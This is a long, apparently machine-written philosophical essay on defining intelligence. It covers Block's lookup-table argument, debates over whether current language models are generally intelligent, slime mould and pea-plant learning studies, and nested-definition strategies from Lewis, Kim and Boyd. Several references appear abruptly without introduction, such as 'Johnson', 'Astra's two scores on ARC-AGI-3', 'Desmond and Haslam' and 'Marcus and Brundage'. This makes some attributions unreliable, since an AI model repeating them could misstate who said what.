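A definition of intelligence may need a clause about method, just as what counts as flight depends partly on how a thing stays up, though not on what its wings are made of. Suppose two systems answer every question equally well, but one works out its answers and the other copies them from a list. If the copier isn't intelligent, a definition based only on behaviour wrongly includes it. A clause about method could exclude the copier, but the people writing it know only human thinking well. They could easily also exclude an alien that learns everything we can by a different internal process.

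### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no purely behavioural definition of intelligence can succeed. Such a definition looks neutral because behaviour is easier to compare across species than inner workings are. Block reads Turing as wanting a definition that covers people, machines and anything else intelligent.

Block first improved the behavioural definition so that his argument wouldn't rest on its weak points. Turing's game relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Block therefore removed the judge. He also allowed for people who could answer well but don't, perhaps because they are paralysed or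 pretending to be stupid. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block then imagined a machine with this capacity. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one side's replies always make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

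The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition, but it only matches and copies. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the consensus among philosophers is that such a machine would not be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes Block's reason and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour is what counts, not the nature of its processes.

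Adding physical tasks to the definition doesn't help. An intelligent being could have eyes that see only a grid of black and white dots, so it could see only a finite number of different images in a given time. Programmers could in principle give a robot a stored response to every possible series of sensations.

Block doesn't think that intelligent beings have to process information as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists on both planets later discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour as unintelligent.

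### The size of the machine

Nobody could build this machine in our universe. Block roughly assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible series of sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even if a person could choose among only five remarks at each turn, the machine would need 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 stored replies to cover three turns and about 12 million to cover ten.

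Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If being intelligent meant being able to converse, the machine would be intelligent in any universe big enough to hold it. This is a good answer to someone who claims to be analysing the concept of intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who follows Carnap and wants only a useful replacement for the everyday concept, since a definition that fails only in physically impossible cases might be useful enough. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful. Smaller fakes are also possible, since a machine with a modest store of replies and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do about as well as ordinary people, who get bored and stop listening.

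The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to amend the definition to require that an intelligent system respond sensibly without the amount of searching exploding as the task gets longer. Block points out that this concedes his own main claim, because the added condition is about internal processing. The condition also doesn't mention humans.

The machine's size matters more when we use behaviour as evidence. No system in our universe can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a system that could discuss anything for an hour would have to do more than look up replies. It could still rely heavily on stored material, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises the possibility that a similarly inefficient process explains many of GPT-4's feats.

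### Who did the thinking

If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it earlier. Block doesn't think every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents. He compares his own machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

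But the machine isn't unintelligent only because its programmers did the thinking. In a note, Block adds that it would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by cosmic accident. The problem is that it only matches and copies. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps related to general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more about it.

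### The argument that current models are intelligent

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes, mostly on the evidence of behaviour. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and look for breadth across domains and strong performance within them. In their view, a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, although it is superhuman at calculation. In a passage that Daily Nous reprints, they write that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They think we should judge machines the same way.

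Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. In February 2026, Johnson judged that the leading models had reached the lower two levels. Other researchers at the same university had found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

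Chen and colleagues also reject the requirement that a system learn efficiently, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. They don't require a system to form its own goals either, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that nobody has specified the task in a truly new situation, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. Choosing good problems does take intelligence, but a system that could solve almost any problem we gave it would still have a very wide range of abilities.

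The calculator fails because its range is narrow, so the contrast doesn't help with Block's machine, which can discuss any topic. Chen and colleagues' account of world models doesn't help either. They say that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, and Block's machine would have those predictions on its tape. If this is a definition, the machine has a world model. The account works better as a guide to evidence, because nobody will ever encounter such a machine.

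### Whether a body is necessary

Some critics say that language models can't be generally intelligent because they have no bodies. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.

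Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because they had defined AGI by human tasks. Controlling a body is a human task, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI by their definition. They could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for it. But Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that they never explain what "cognitive" means. Without an explanation, they can leave out whichever human abilities they like. Story's objection is fair, but it counts against their definition rather than their view of bodies. Someone who doesn't define general intelligence by human tasks can consistently say that it doesn't require a body.

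Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, because hardly anyone requires a human body and many people are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. As Conner understands it, the real requirement is that a system receives feedback from its environment and adapts to it. This requirement includes no species-specific trait, and Legg and Hutter build something similar into their formula. But a system doesn't need limbs to meet it. The alien gets feedback from our replies, and a program that writes code gets feedback when it runs the code and reads the error messages.

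A body might also matter as a source of knowledge. One commenter at Leiter Reports argued that people have a much richer intelligence because they have to find their way about in the material world, while language models have no notion of how things are outside text. Brian Leiter added that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often leave their real reasons out of their written opinions. Someone replied that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant person who had learned law only from published opinions would probably make the same mistake. Models also no longer learn only from text.

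### Similarity to humans as evidence

In a comment that appears at both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table could do every task that involves only a keyboard. He then argues that considering a system's origins and workings isn't biased. We understand intelligence from our own case, and we attribute it to others when we think they are doing something similar in a similar way. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit in a shop grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin would more readily accept that a silicon-based alien was intelligent, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so he isn't simply favouring humans or life on Earth.

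This is persuasive as a point about evidence. A teacher who reads a perfect exam paper has good reason to ask whether the student had the answers beforehand. But evidence of intelligence need not be part of what intelligence is. Someone who has grown up and gone to school can probably think, but a being that came into existence fully formed might think too. A definition that required processes "appropriately similar" to ours would also have to specify in which respects, and a strict answer would exclude the Martians.

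Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent. The lookup table example doesn't show this, because a language model is far too small to be a lookup table.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, objects to treating humans and language models as comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. But people designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, roughly a piece of a word. Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without intelligence, so establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

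However, "predicting the next token" describes a task without specifying how a system does it. For example, a system could continue "347 + 589 =" by remembering the answer or by adding the numbers. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's standard also seems too demanding, because it would imply that we had no evidence of human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do.

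Feser also argues from mechanism, but he defines intelligence differently, as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. This definition sets a condition on inner workings but includes no obviously human trait, and an alien could meet it. Feser denies that computers can, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic, however good the tricks became. But neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to meanings either, so the argument needs a further reason why people can grasp meanings and machines can't.

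### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two biases. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that whenever a model fails a test, it lacks the ability being tested. Something else about the test may have caused the failure, just as nerves can make a student fail an exam on material she knows well. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from the human one.

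Their best example of a misleading failure concerns grammar. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man who the dogs like carries are heavy". Each verb has to agree with its own noun, which may be several words away. People did better than the models on the difficult sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Lampinen (2023) repeated the comparison after adding a few examples to the models' prompts to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect a difference in test conditions, because only one of the setups preserved its reasoning.

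A model's defenders could blame every failure on the test, so there has to be some limit on when that excuse counts. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles in which, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Models did well on such puzzles but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from another part. The most direct way to find out is to look inside the model. So even someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour may need to know about inner workings to interpret a test.

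### Requiring a method that handles new cases

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism with addition. They would call a model competent if it had learned a general, flexible procedure for adding numbers, even if people use a different one, but not if it relied on a giant table of memorised sums. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million correct entries, but it wouldn't include 1,000 + 1.

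A definition could require that a system have some method for handling cases it has no stored answer to, without specifying the method. The Martians and the alien with the different internal process would both meet this requirement. Specifying the method would then define narrower kinds of intelligence, such as intelligence that works as ours does.

Block's machine is harder to exclude than the table of sums, because its programmers have covered every conversation of up to an hour, so clever questions within that hour can't expose it. But if part of the tape were erased and the conversation reached that part, the machine would have no reply, while a person who forgets a favourite answer can usually think of another. The machine also runs out of replies after an hour. Block responds to complaints about this limit that people can't talk forever either, because they die. His response doesn't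 apply to the erased tape, which shows that the machine can't produce a reply that isn't already there.

The requirement therefore excludes the lookup table without mentioning humans, brains or language. It depends on what happens inside the system, so Block is right that behaviour alone is not enough. The requirement also has to apply to the system's own method. A two-way radio gives sensible replies to new questions because a person is at the other end, and Jones copes with new chess positions because the grandmasters can cope with them.

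Real systems can combine memorised answers with a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on clock addition, where five hours after nine is two. Such a network can contain a general procedure while memorised answers still interfere with it, until further training removes those answers. Because a network can be partly a lookup table, one has to ask which problems it could still solve without its memorised answers.

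A harder case is a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would say. It could handle new questions as well as you do, so it would count as intelligent under the requirement. Block thinks it arguably isn't, because it is only calculating trajectories to mimic you, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. In a note on a similar device, he says we can call it unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. That would exclude the simulation, but it makes the human mind the standard again, and it could exclude the Martians if their minds are organised differently enough. It seems better to accept the simulation as intelligent.

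A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, so within arithmetic it handles new cases too. A definition of broad intelligence can exclude it because its range is narrow, as Chen and colleagues' definition does. A definition of intelligence in general doesn't require a wide range, so excluding the calculator would require another reason.

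## How simple an intelligent system can be

A definition of intelligence that leaves out every human trait can end up true of almost anything, an error Block called liberalism. Under such a definition, it is hard to justify excluding a pocket calculator or a thermostat, which detects the temperature, responds to it and usually keeps the house at 20 °C whatever the weather. Hoffmann (2022), in *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism*, observes that almost all psychologists' definitions of intelligence include the ability to adapt to the environment. Taken literally, even a river does that when it takes a new course around a landslide.

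### Thermostats, evolution and groups

Three definitions that leave humans out disagree about the simplest cases.

| Case | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low score | Not intelligent | Zero |
| Slime mould | Low score | Doubtful, since it learns few kinds of thing | Above zero if it learns |
| Plant | Low score | Doubtful even if it learns | Above zero if it learns |
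| Natural selection | A score, if someone specifies its actions and rewards | Not intelligent | Above zero if a lineage counts as a learner |
| Ant colony or firm | A score as one agent | Intelligent if it learns as a whole | Above zero if it learns as a whole |

Natural selection is the strangest case, because it has produced a wider range of solutions than any engineer, including eyes, wings and echolocation. Wang excludes it by requiring adaptation to happen within one system's lifetime. Chollet's formula could give a lineage credit for each new ability, but it would also count the experience of all its ancestors against it, so the score would be tiny. Perhaps a better reason for excluding natural selection is that it has no goals. A bat tries to catch moths, but bats' hearing improved only because those that heard better left more offspring.

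A group can count as one agent if it acts as one, but its intelligence can differ from that of its members. A firm of intelligent people, for example, may act unintelligently. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, simulated groups of programs that vote on answers, and asked whether a group could be more or less intelligent than its best member. A majority vote can be more or less accurate than the best voter. If three members are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the vote is right 78% of the time. If one is instead right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than letting the best member decide.

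### A slime mould in a maze and on a map of Tokyo

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould with no neurons. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) reports that it is a single cell with millions of nuclei and can grow to 900 square centimetres. Its body is a network of tubes that contract rhythmically and push fluid back and forth.

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Intelligence*, let the cell fill every corridor of a small maze and then placed food at two points connected by only four possible routes. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube ran along the shortest path. The researchers wrote that cellular materials "can show a primitive intelligence".

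Ten years later, Tero, Takagi and colleagues set a harder problem in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*. They laid out 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and placed a slime mould on Tokyo. It spread over the available space, then thinned out into a network of tubes connecting the food. The researchers compared 21 such networks with the real railways, using the shortest network that could connect all the cities as the unit of measurement.

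| | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | about 1.8 | 1.75 |
| Average distance between cities along the network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Single breaks that would cut off part of the network | 4% | 20% |

The slime mould's networks matched the railways on length and directness but were more vulnerable to breaks. When bright light, which the mould avoids, represented mountains and water, the share of single breaks that would disconnect part of the network fell to 14%. The networks also varied a good deal between trials.

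Tero and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with a model in which every tube obeys the same rule. Let D be how easily fluid passes through a tube, L the tube's length and p the difference in pressure between its ends. The flow is

Q = D × p / L,

and D changes at the rate

f(Q) − D, where f(Q) = Q^γ / (1 + Q^γ).

A tube widens when its flow is strong and shrinks when its flow is weak. The number γ controls how sharply tubes respond. Suppose two tubes connect two pieces of food, and one tube is twice as long as the other. Both start with D = 0.5, the total flow is 2 and γ is 1.8. The short tube carries a flow of 1.33 and the long one 0.67, so f is 0.63 for the short tube and 0.33 for the long one. As a result, the short tube widens and the long one narrows. The short tube then takes even more of the flow, and the long one eventually disappears.

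The experiments show that the slime mould can find short paths and build efficient networks without central control, and no part of the cell has to compare whole routes. They don't show that it plans or learns. If its rule for finding paths is built in, it handles new mazes much as a calculator's procedure handles new sums. It would then have nothing left to learn, so the maze would add nothing to its score under Chollet's formula.

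The resemblance to a railway also depends on what researchers choose to compare. *Model organism as boundary object* (Dębińska, 2026) points out that very different processes can produce the same network, and that an empty dish lacks the social surroundings in which people build networks. In a similar project Dębińska observed, the researchers left out the slime moulds that escaped from their dishes and wandered around the walls of the incubator.

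Experiments that Reid reviews provide better evidence of learning. In one, researchers exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and the cells slowed down each time. After three exposures, they slowed down when the fourth was due, even though it didn't come. In another, the cells had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they gradually stopped hesitating at the quinine, but they still avoided caffeine, so they had not become tired or insensitive. The results with salt are less clear, because one group found that slime moulds got used to it and another found that they avoided it more.

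Slime moulds can also cope with a change in a problem. In a maze with over 32,000 routes, they only occasionally found a shortest one at first, but always found one after researchers altered the maze. Ant colonies given the same maze tended to settle on the best route faster, but adapted less well when it changed. This comparison judges a single cell and an ant colony on the same problem, so it doesn't require the solvers to have brains or to be the same kind of individual.

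### Pea seedlings, a fan and a blue light

A shoot that bends towards light is following a built-in response, as a thermostat does. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) trained pea seedlings roughly as Ivan Pavlov trained dogs, to test whether plants can also learn. Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan started blowing from one arm, and an hour later a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light shone from the same arm as the fan, and for others from the opposite arm. The researchers varied the light's position between sessions, so only the fan predicted it.

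On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. All 19 that the researchers left undisturbed grew towards the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 got only the fan, placed so that it predicted light from the other arm, and 17 of them grew into that arm. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that plants and animals share the ability to learn by association.

The contrast with the undisturbed seedlings is striking, but 17 out of 26 is not far from chance, since 26 coin tosses give at least 17 heads about one time in twelve. The fan might simply have disrupted the seedlings' usual growth towards the last light. In a second experiment, seedlings trained during their daytime showed the effect again, but in two groups trained at other times, only 47% and 20% followed the fan.

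*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment with more seedlings and an observer who didn't know how each plant had been trained. Seedlings tested with the fan did not differ significantly from controls, whether light and fan had come from the same arm during training (61 seedlings, 60 controls, p = 0.34) or from opposite arms (42 seedlings, 40 controls, p = 0.39). Markel also found no sign that the fan itself attracted or repelled seedlings. However, the controls grew towards where the light had last been only slightly more often than expected by chance.

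That last result became the main point of dispute. The original team (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that light can't be used to train plants unless it reliably attracts them, and suggested that stray light had confused Markel's seedlings. Markel (2020) answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* that most of the light came from inside each seedling's own tube. Markel thought it more surprising that the original controls had followed the last hour of light every time, since seedlings of another species have barely begun to bend after an hour.

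Markel's experiment was therefore a poor test of whether peas can learn, but it weakens the original claim, which relies on that perfect response from the controls. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the study. The University of Murcia planned one with time-lapse photography because the opaque tubes in both studies had hidden the growing seedlings. Its project page gives no result.

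The one newer positive finding came in 2025, when *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reported that after tomato plants had experienced ultrasound and drought together, one of these alone could trigger the gene activity that normally went with the other, even five days later. But a change in gene activity need not change what a plant does. *Debunking a myth* (2020) cites a review of earlier positive studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of them. Whether plants learn by association is still an open question.

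### The case for a wide concept and its cost

Researchers on "basal cognition" would study plants and slime moulds alongside animals without waiting for the answer. Pamela Lyon and colleagues argue, in Reid's summary, that complex minds evolved from simpler systems, so researchers should start with the simplest organisms that show memory or decision-making and work up. Starting with humans and working down makes it too easy to assume that these abilities need a brain. *On Having No Head*, a 2016 article co-written by the biologist Michael Levin, calls the slime mould a "base case" for understanding what goal-directed activity in cells, bodies and behaviour has in common.

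The wide concept of intelligence has already been fruitful, as Carnap would require. In one experiment, slime moulds had no preference between two options, one of which had better food but brighter light. When researchers added a third, worse option, the slime moulds began to prefer one of the original two. Slime moulds have no brain regions or dopamine, which scientists had used to explain such irrational choices, so those explanations must be incomplete. Slime moulds also judge differences in length by ratio rather than absolute size, as people, birds and insects do with many quantities.

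These findings support a wide concept of decision-making more clearly than a wide concept of intelligence. If every organism that keeps itself alive is intelligent, calling an organism intelligent adds nothing to calling it alive. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, gives the example of plants that flower only after a cold winter. They retain an effect of the cold, but this doesn't mean they have learned anything. She uses "cognition" for the wider capacity to combine information and adjust responses, and "intelligence" for flexible problem solving when more than one response is available.

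Without such distinctions, even specialists have trouble telling intelligence from mere behaviour. In a 2022 survey, *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, researchers rated examples of plant behaviour, only some of which the survey classed as intelligent. Only two respondents, out of well over a hundred, could tell which ones those were.

### Intelligence and biological success

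A very wide concept of intelligence is appealing partly because people confuse intelligence with success. Grasses cover much of the Earth's land and survive grazing because their leaves grow from the base. They do this without planning, and we can explain it without calling them intelligent.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may not help a species persist. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years and horseshoe crabs for 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has invented several ways to destroy itself. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and have flexible diets, rather than to be especially clever. Larger brains can help individual birds survive, but larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

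Some of these comparisons are unfair, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and humans also belong to a group, the mammals, that is over 200 million years old. One surviving generally intelligent species can't show what usually happens to such species, and Klotz partly accepts this by calling the experiment unfinished. Even if the argument is wrong about extinction, it matters for definitions, because asking whether intelligence helps a species survive makes sense only if intelligence and survival are different things. A definition that equated them would rate grass as more intelligent than people if grass outlasted us.

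### A threshold or a scale

Rosciglione sets a minimum for cognition. An organism must combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly among responses, use information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus–response description can't capture. A thermostat doesn't meet these criteria, and neither does a plant response that depends on a single trigger. Applying the criteria to machines would require replacing "organism" with "system".

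A threshold for intelligence always excludes some systems, but its exact position can be hard to justify. A heating controller that combines the indoor temperature, the weather forecast and the occupants' habits over the past week partly meets some of these criteria. Someone has to decide how much flexibility is enough, and two slightly different controllers could be classified differently as a result.

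A scale avoids that decision, since a slime mould, a bee and a dog can all be intelligent to different degrees. But a scale excludes a system only if that system scores zero. On Legg and Hutter's scale, even an agent that does nothing scores above zero, because some environments give rewards regardless of what the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe improve on this with balanced environments, in which an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero, although an agent that follows a fixed rule could still score higher by luck.

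Zero has a clearer meaning on Chollet's scale, where a system scores zero if what is built into it already covers every case it will face. This gives a reason to exclude the ordinary thermostat and the calculator, whose procedure covers every sum that fits on its display. Nobody has to choose a minimum score above zero at which intelligence begins, much as nobody has to choose a minimum speed at which movement begins.

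The drawback of this approach is that a thermostat that learns when its owners get up also scores slightly above zero. That seems acceptable for intelligence in general, which includes very narrow kinds. But no natural zero separates a broad range from a narrow one, so anyone defining broad intelligence has to set a threshold for how wide the range must be.

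## How to build definitions that nest

A definition of intelligence that includes bees is compatible with a stricter one that requires a wide range, provided the stricter one nests under it. There are several ways to connect a general definition with narrower ones. They differ in how much the narrower kinds must have in common, and each has a weakness.

### Adding a condition or specifying a value

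Aristotle's method adds a distinguishing condition to a general concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* gives the example of a triangle, a polygon with three sides. In the same way, machine intelligence would be intelligence that belongs to a machine.

Leibniz noticed a problem with this method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*. The two parts of such a definition have equal status, so its form doesn't show which part is the general concept. An intelligent machine is both a kind of intelligent thing and a kind of machine. A psychologist and an engineer could accept the same definition, but the psychologist would then compare the machine with other intelligent things, such as octopuses, and the engineer would compare it with other machines, such as tractors.

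Colour concepts nest differently. Scarlet is a specific way of being red, and red is a specific way of being coloured, so anything scarlet must also be red and coloured. But the only thing one could add to "coloured" to get "red" is redness itself. Philosophers call colour a determinable and red one of its determinates. Anything coloured must have some particular colour, and it can't be both red and blue all over. Hue, saturation and brightness together specify one shade.

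If intelligence is like colour, every intelligent being has some particular range, speed and stock of built-in knowledge. People would then differ from octopuses only in these values, just as a gull and a jet differ only in the numbers that go into the formula for lift. But we know the dimensions of colour and don't know those of intelligence, so smell may be a better comparison. To use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether pine smells more like roses or violets. It is just as unclear whether an octopus's intelligence is closer to a crow's or to a language model's.

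### A role with different occupants

The philosopher David Lewis thought that a word for a mental state refers to whatever fills a certain role, much as "head of government" refers to a prime minister in Britain and a president in the United States. Pain, in his view, is the state that typically results from injury and typically causes distress, groaning and efforts to make it stop.

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind and no neurons. Pinching its skin inflates many small cavities in its feet, and the inflation makes it groan and try to stop the pinching. If the firing of certain nerve fibres fills the role of pain in humans, that firing is pain in humans, and the inflation is pain in Martians. So the mental term has one general meaning and a different physical basis in each species:

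pain in species s = the state that fills the pain role in s.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) allowed that currents on a silicon chip, or even a huge assembly of beer cans, could in principle fill such a role. We can find out what does fill it in a given case only through science.

This method works only if the description of the role is free of species-specific traits. Lewis noted that describing a kick in football by the angle of the knee would tie the role to human bodies, and he wanted to allow for the possibility that everyday psychology applies to aliens of another shape. He suggested describing the kick as one that would send a suitable ball within a team-mate's reach. Even this assumes some sort of foot. Lewis took his roles from everyday psychology, which people developed by watching one another for thousands of years, so other human traits could easily remain in them.

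Lewis also wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. On Lewis's account, the madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the role of pain in most humans. Whether someone is in pain therefore depends partly on which population we compare them with. Lewis favoured a population that is our own, since "pain" is our word, that includes the individual, that the individual is typical of, and that is a natural kind, such as a species. These preferences can conflict. A mad Martian belongs to the Martian population but is not typical of it, and a one-of-a-kind robot has no species.

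A definition of intelligence doesn't need this part of Lewis's account. Suppose a man's brain is in the state that enables other people to solve problems, but he could never solve one himself. It would be odd to call him intelligent because of what that state does in others. An intelligent individual has to be able to solve problems itself, and its species matters only for describing how it does so.

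### Kim's comparison with jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted for the sake of argument that different physical states can fill one role, but thought this cast doubt on the general kind. He compared pain with jade, which was once thought to be a single mineral but is really two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If millions of green jade samples all turned out to be jadeite, they would be poor evidence that jade in general is green, because none of them would be nephrite. Similarly, experiments might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If the explanation lies in how human brains are wired, we have no reason to expect the same of Martians.

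Kim's two main premises are that science sorts things into kinds by what they can cause, and that a particular pain can cause only what its physical basis can cause. So if the physical bases of pain in people, reptiles and Martians have different causal powers, these pains belong to different scientific kinds. There would be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain, but no general theory of pain. The philosopher Endicott describes the resulting strategy as replacing the general property with a separate property for each species. The splitting could continue within a species, because brains differ from person to person and change over a lifetime. Kim thought human psychology was possible only because people happen to be similar enough.

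Definitions can still nest despite this objection. Every piece of jadeite is still jade, and Kim agreed that speakers can share a concept of jade, or of pain, without there being one natural kind behind it. But the definitions may not meet Carnap's further requirement of fruitfulness, because if human, octopus and machine intelligence share only a role, studying one may teach us nothing about the others.

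*Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, rejects his conclusion. Flight suggests one reason to doubt it, since one theory of lift covers both feathered and aluminium wings. Nobody knows yet whether the physical bases of intelligence differ in the respects that matter. They may share a physical basis that researchers have missed, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests is possible for memory. Some regularities do hold across very different bodies. For example, slime moulds and people both judge quantities by ratio, which would be a coincidence if intelligence were like jade.

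### Clusters of properties

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that members of a natural kind need not all share any one property. On his account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs typically have four legs, fur and a bark. A three-legged dog is still a dog, and so is a hairless one, while common descent and interbreeding explain why the properties usually go together. The simplest rule of this type is

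x belongs to the kind if it has at least k of the n properties.

Reasoning, memory, planning and learning from others might form such a cluster, and a solitary octopus could still qualify without learning from others. A cluster can also contain smaller clusters with their own mechanisms. This offers an answer to Kim, since human pain and pain in general could both be kinds.

However, members of a cluster may have very little in common. If the rule is three properties out of six, one being can have the first three and another the last three. Marcus and Brundage's test avoids this problem by requiring success on eight tasks out of ten, so any two systems that pass must have succeeded on at least six of the same tasks. A narrower cluster nests within a wider one only if its rule requires membership of the wider one.

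Someone also has to choose which traits go on the list. Desmond and Haslam's traits would form a cluster, but a distinctly human one. It is also unclear whether having the same abilities would make a language model a member, since they probably occur together in the model because it was trained on human writing, and in us because of evolution and childhood. Requiring the same mechanism would exclude the model, while dropping that requirement would leave only the list to decide membership.

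### A measure with adjustable settings

A car's fuel consumption depends on its speed, its load and the road, so testers have to state these conditions. The same measure then gives consumption in town, on motorways or up mountains. Stating the conditions is like specifying a colour, except that the tester chooses the road, whereas the shade of a dress doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know about it.

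Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, proposed a measure of this type for any species. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it. The settings are the concept, the judges and a tolerance ε. A system passes if

the largest difference, for any judge, between the score of the originals and the score of the new examples is at most ε.

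Suppose the concept is frames from films by the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and the strictest judge accepts 90% of real frames as genuine but only 82% of a machine's. The difference is 0.08, so the machine passes with a tolerance of 0.1 and fails with one of 0.05. If the concept is human conversation and the judges are people, the measure becomes the Turing test. A system is more general if it can pass on a wider range of concepts. Pigeons can classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training, which Ng would count as intelligence about one concept.

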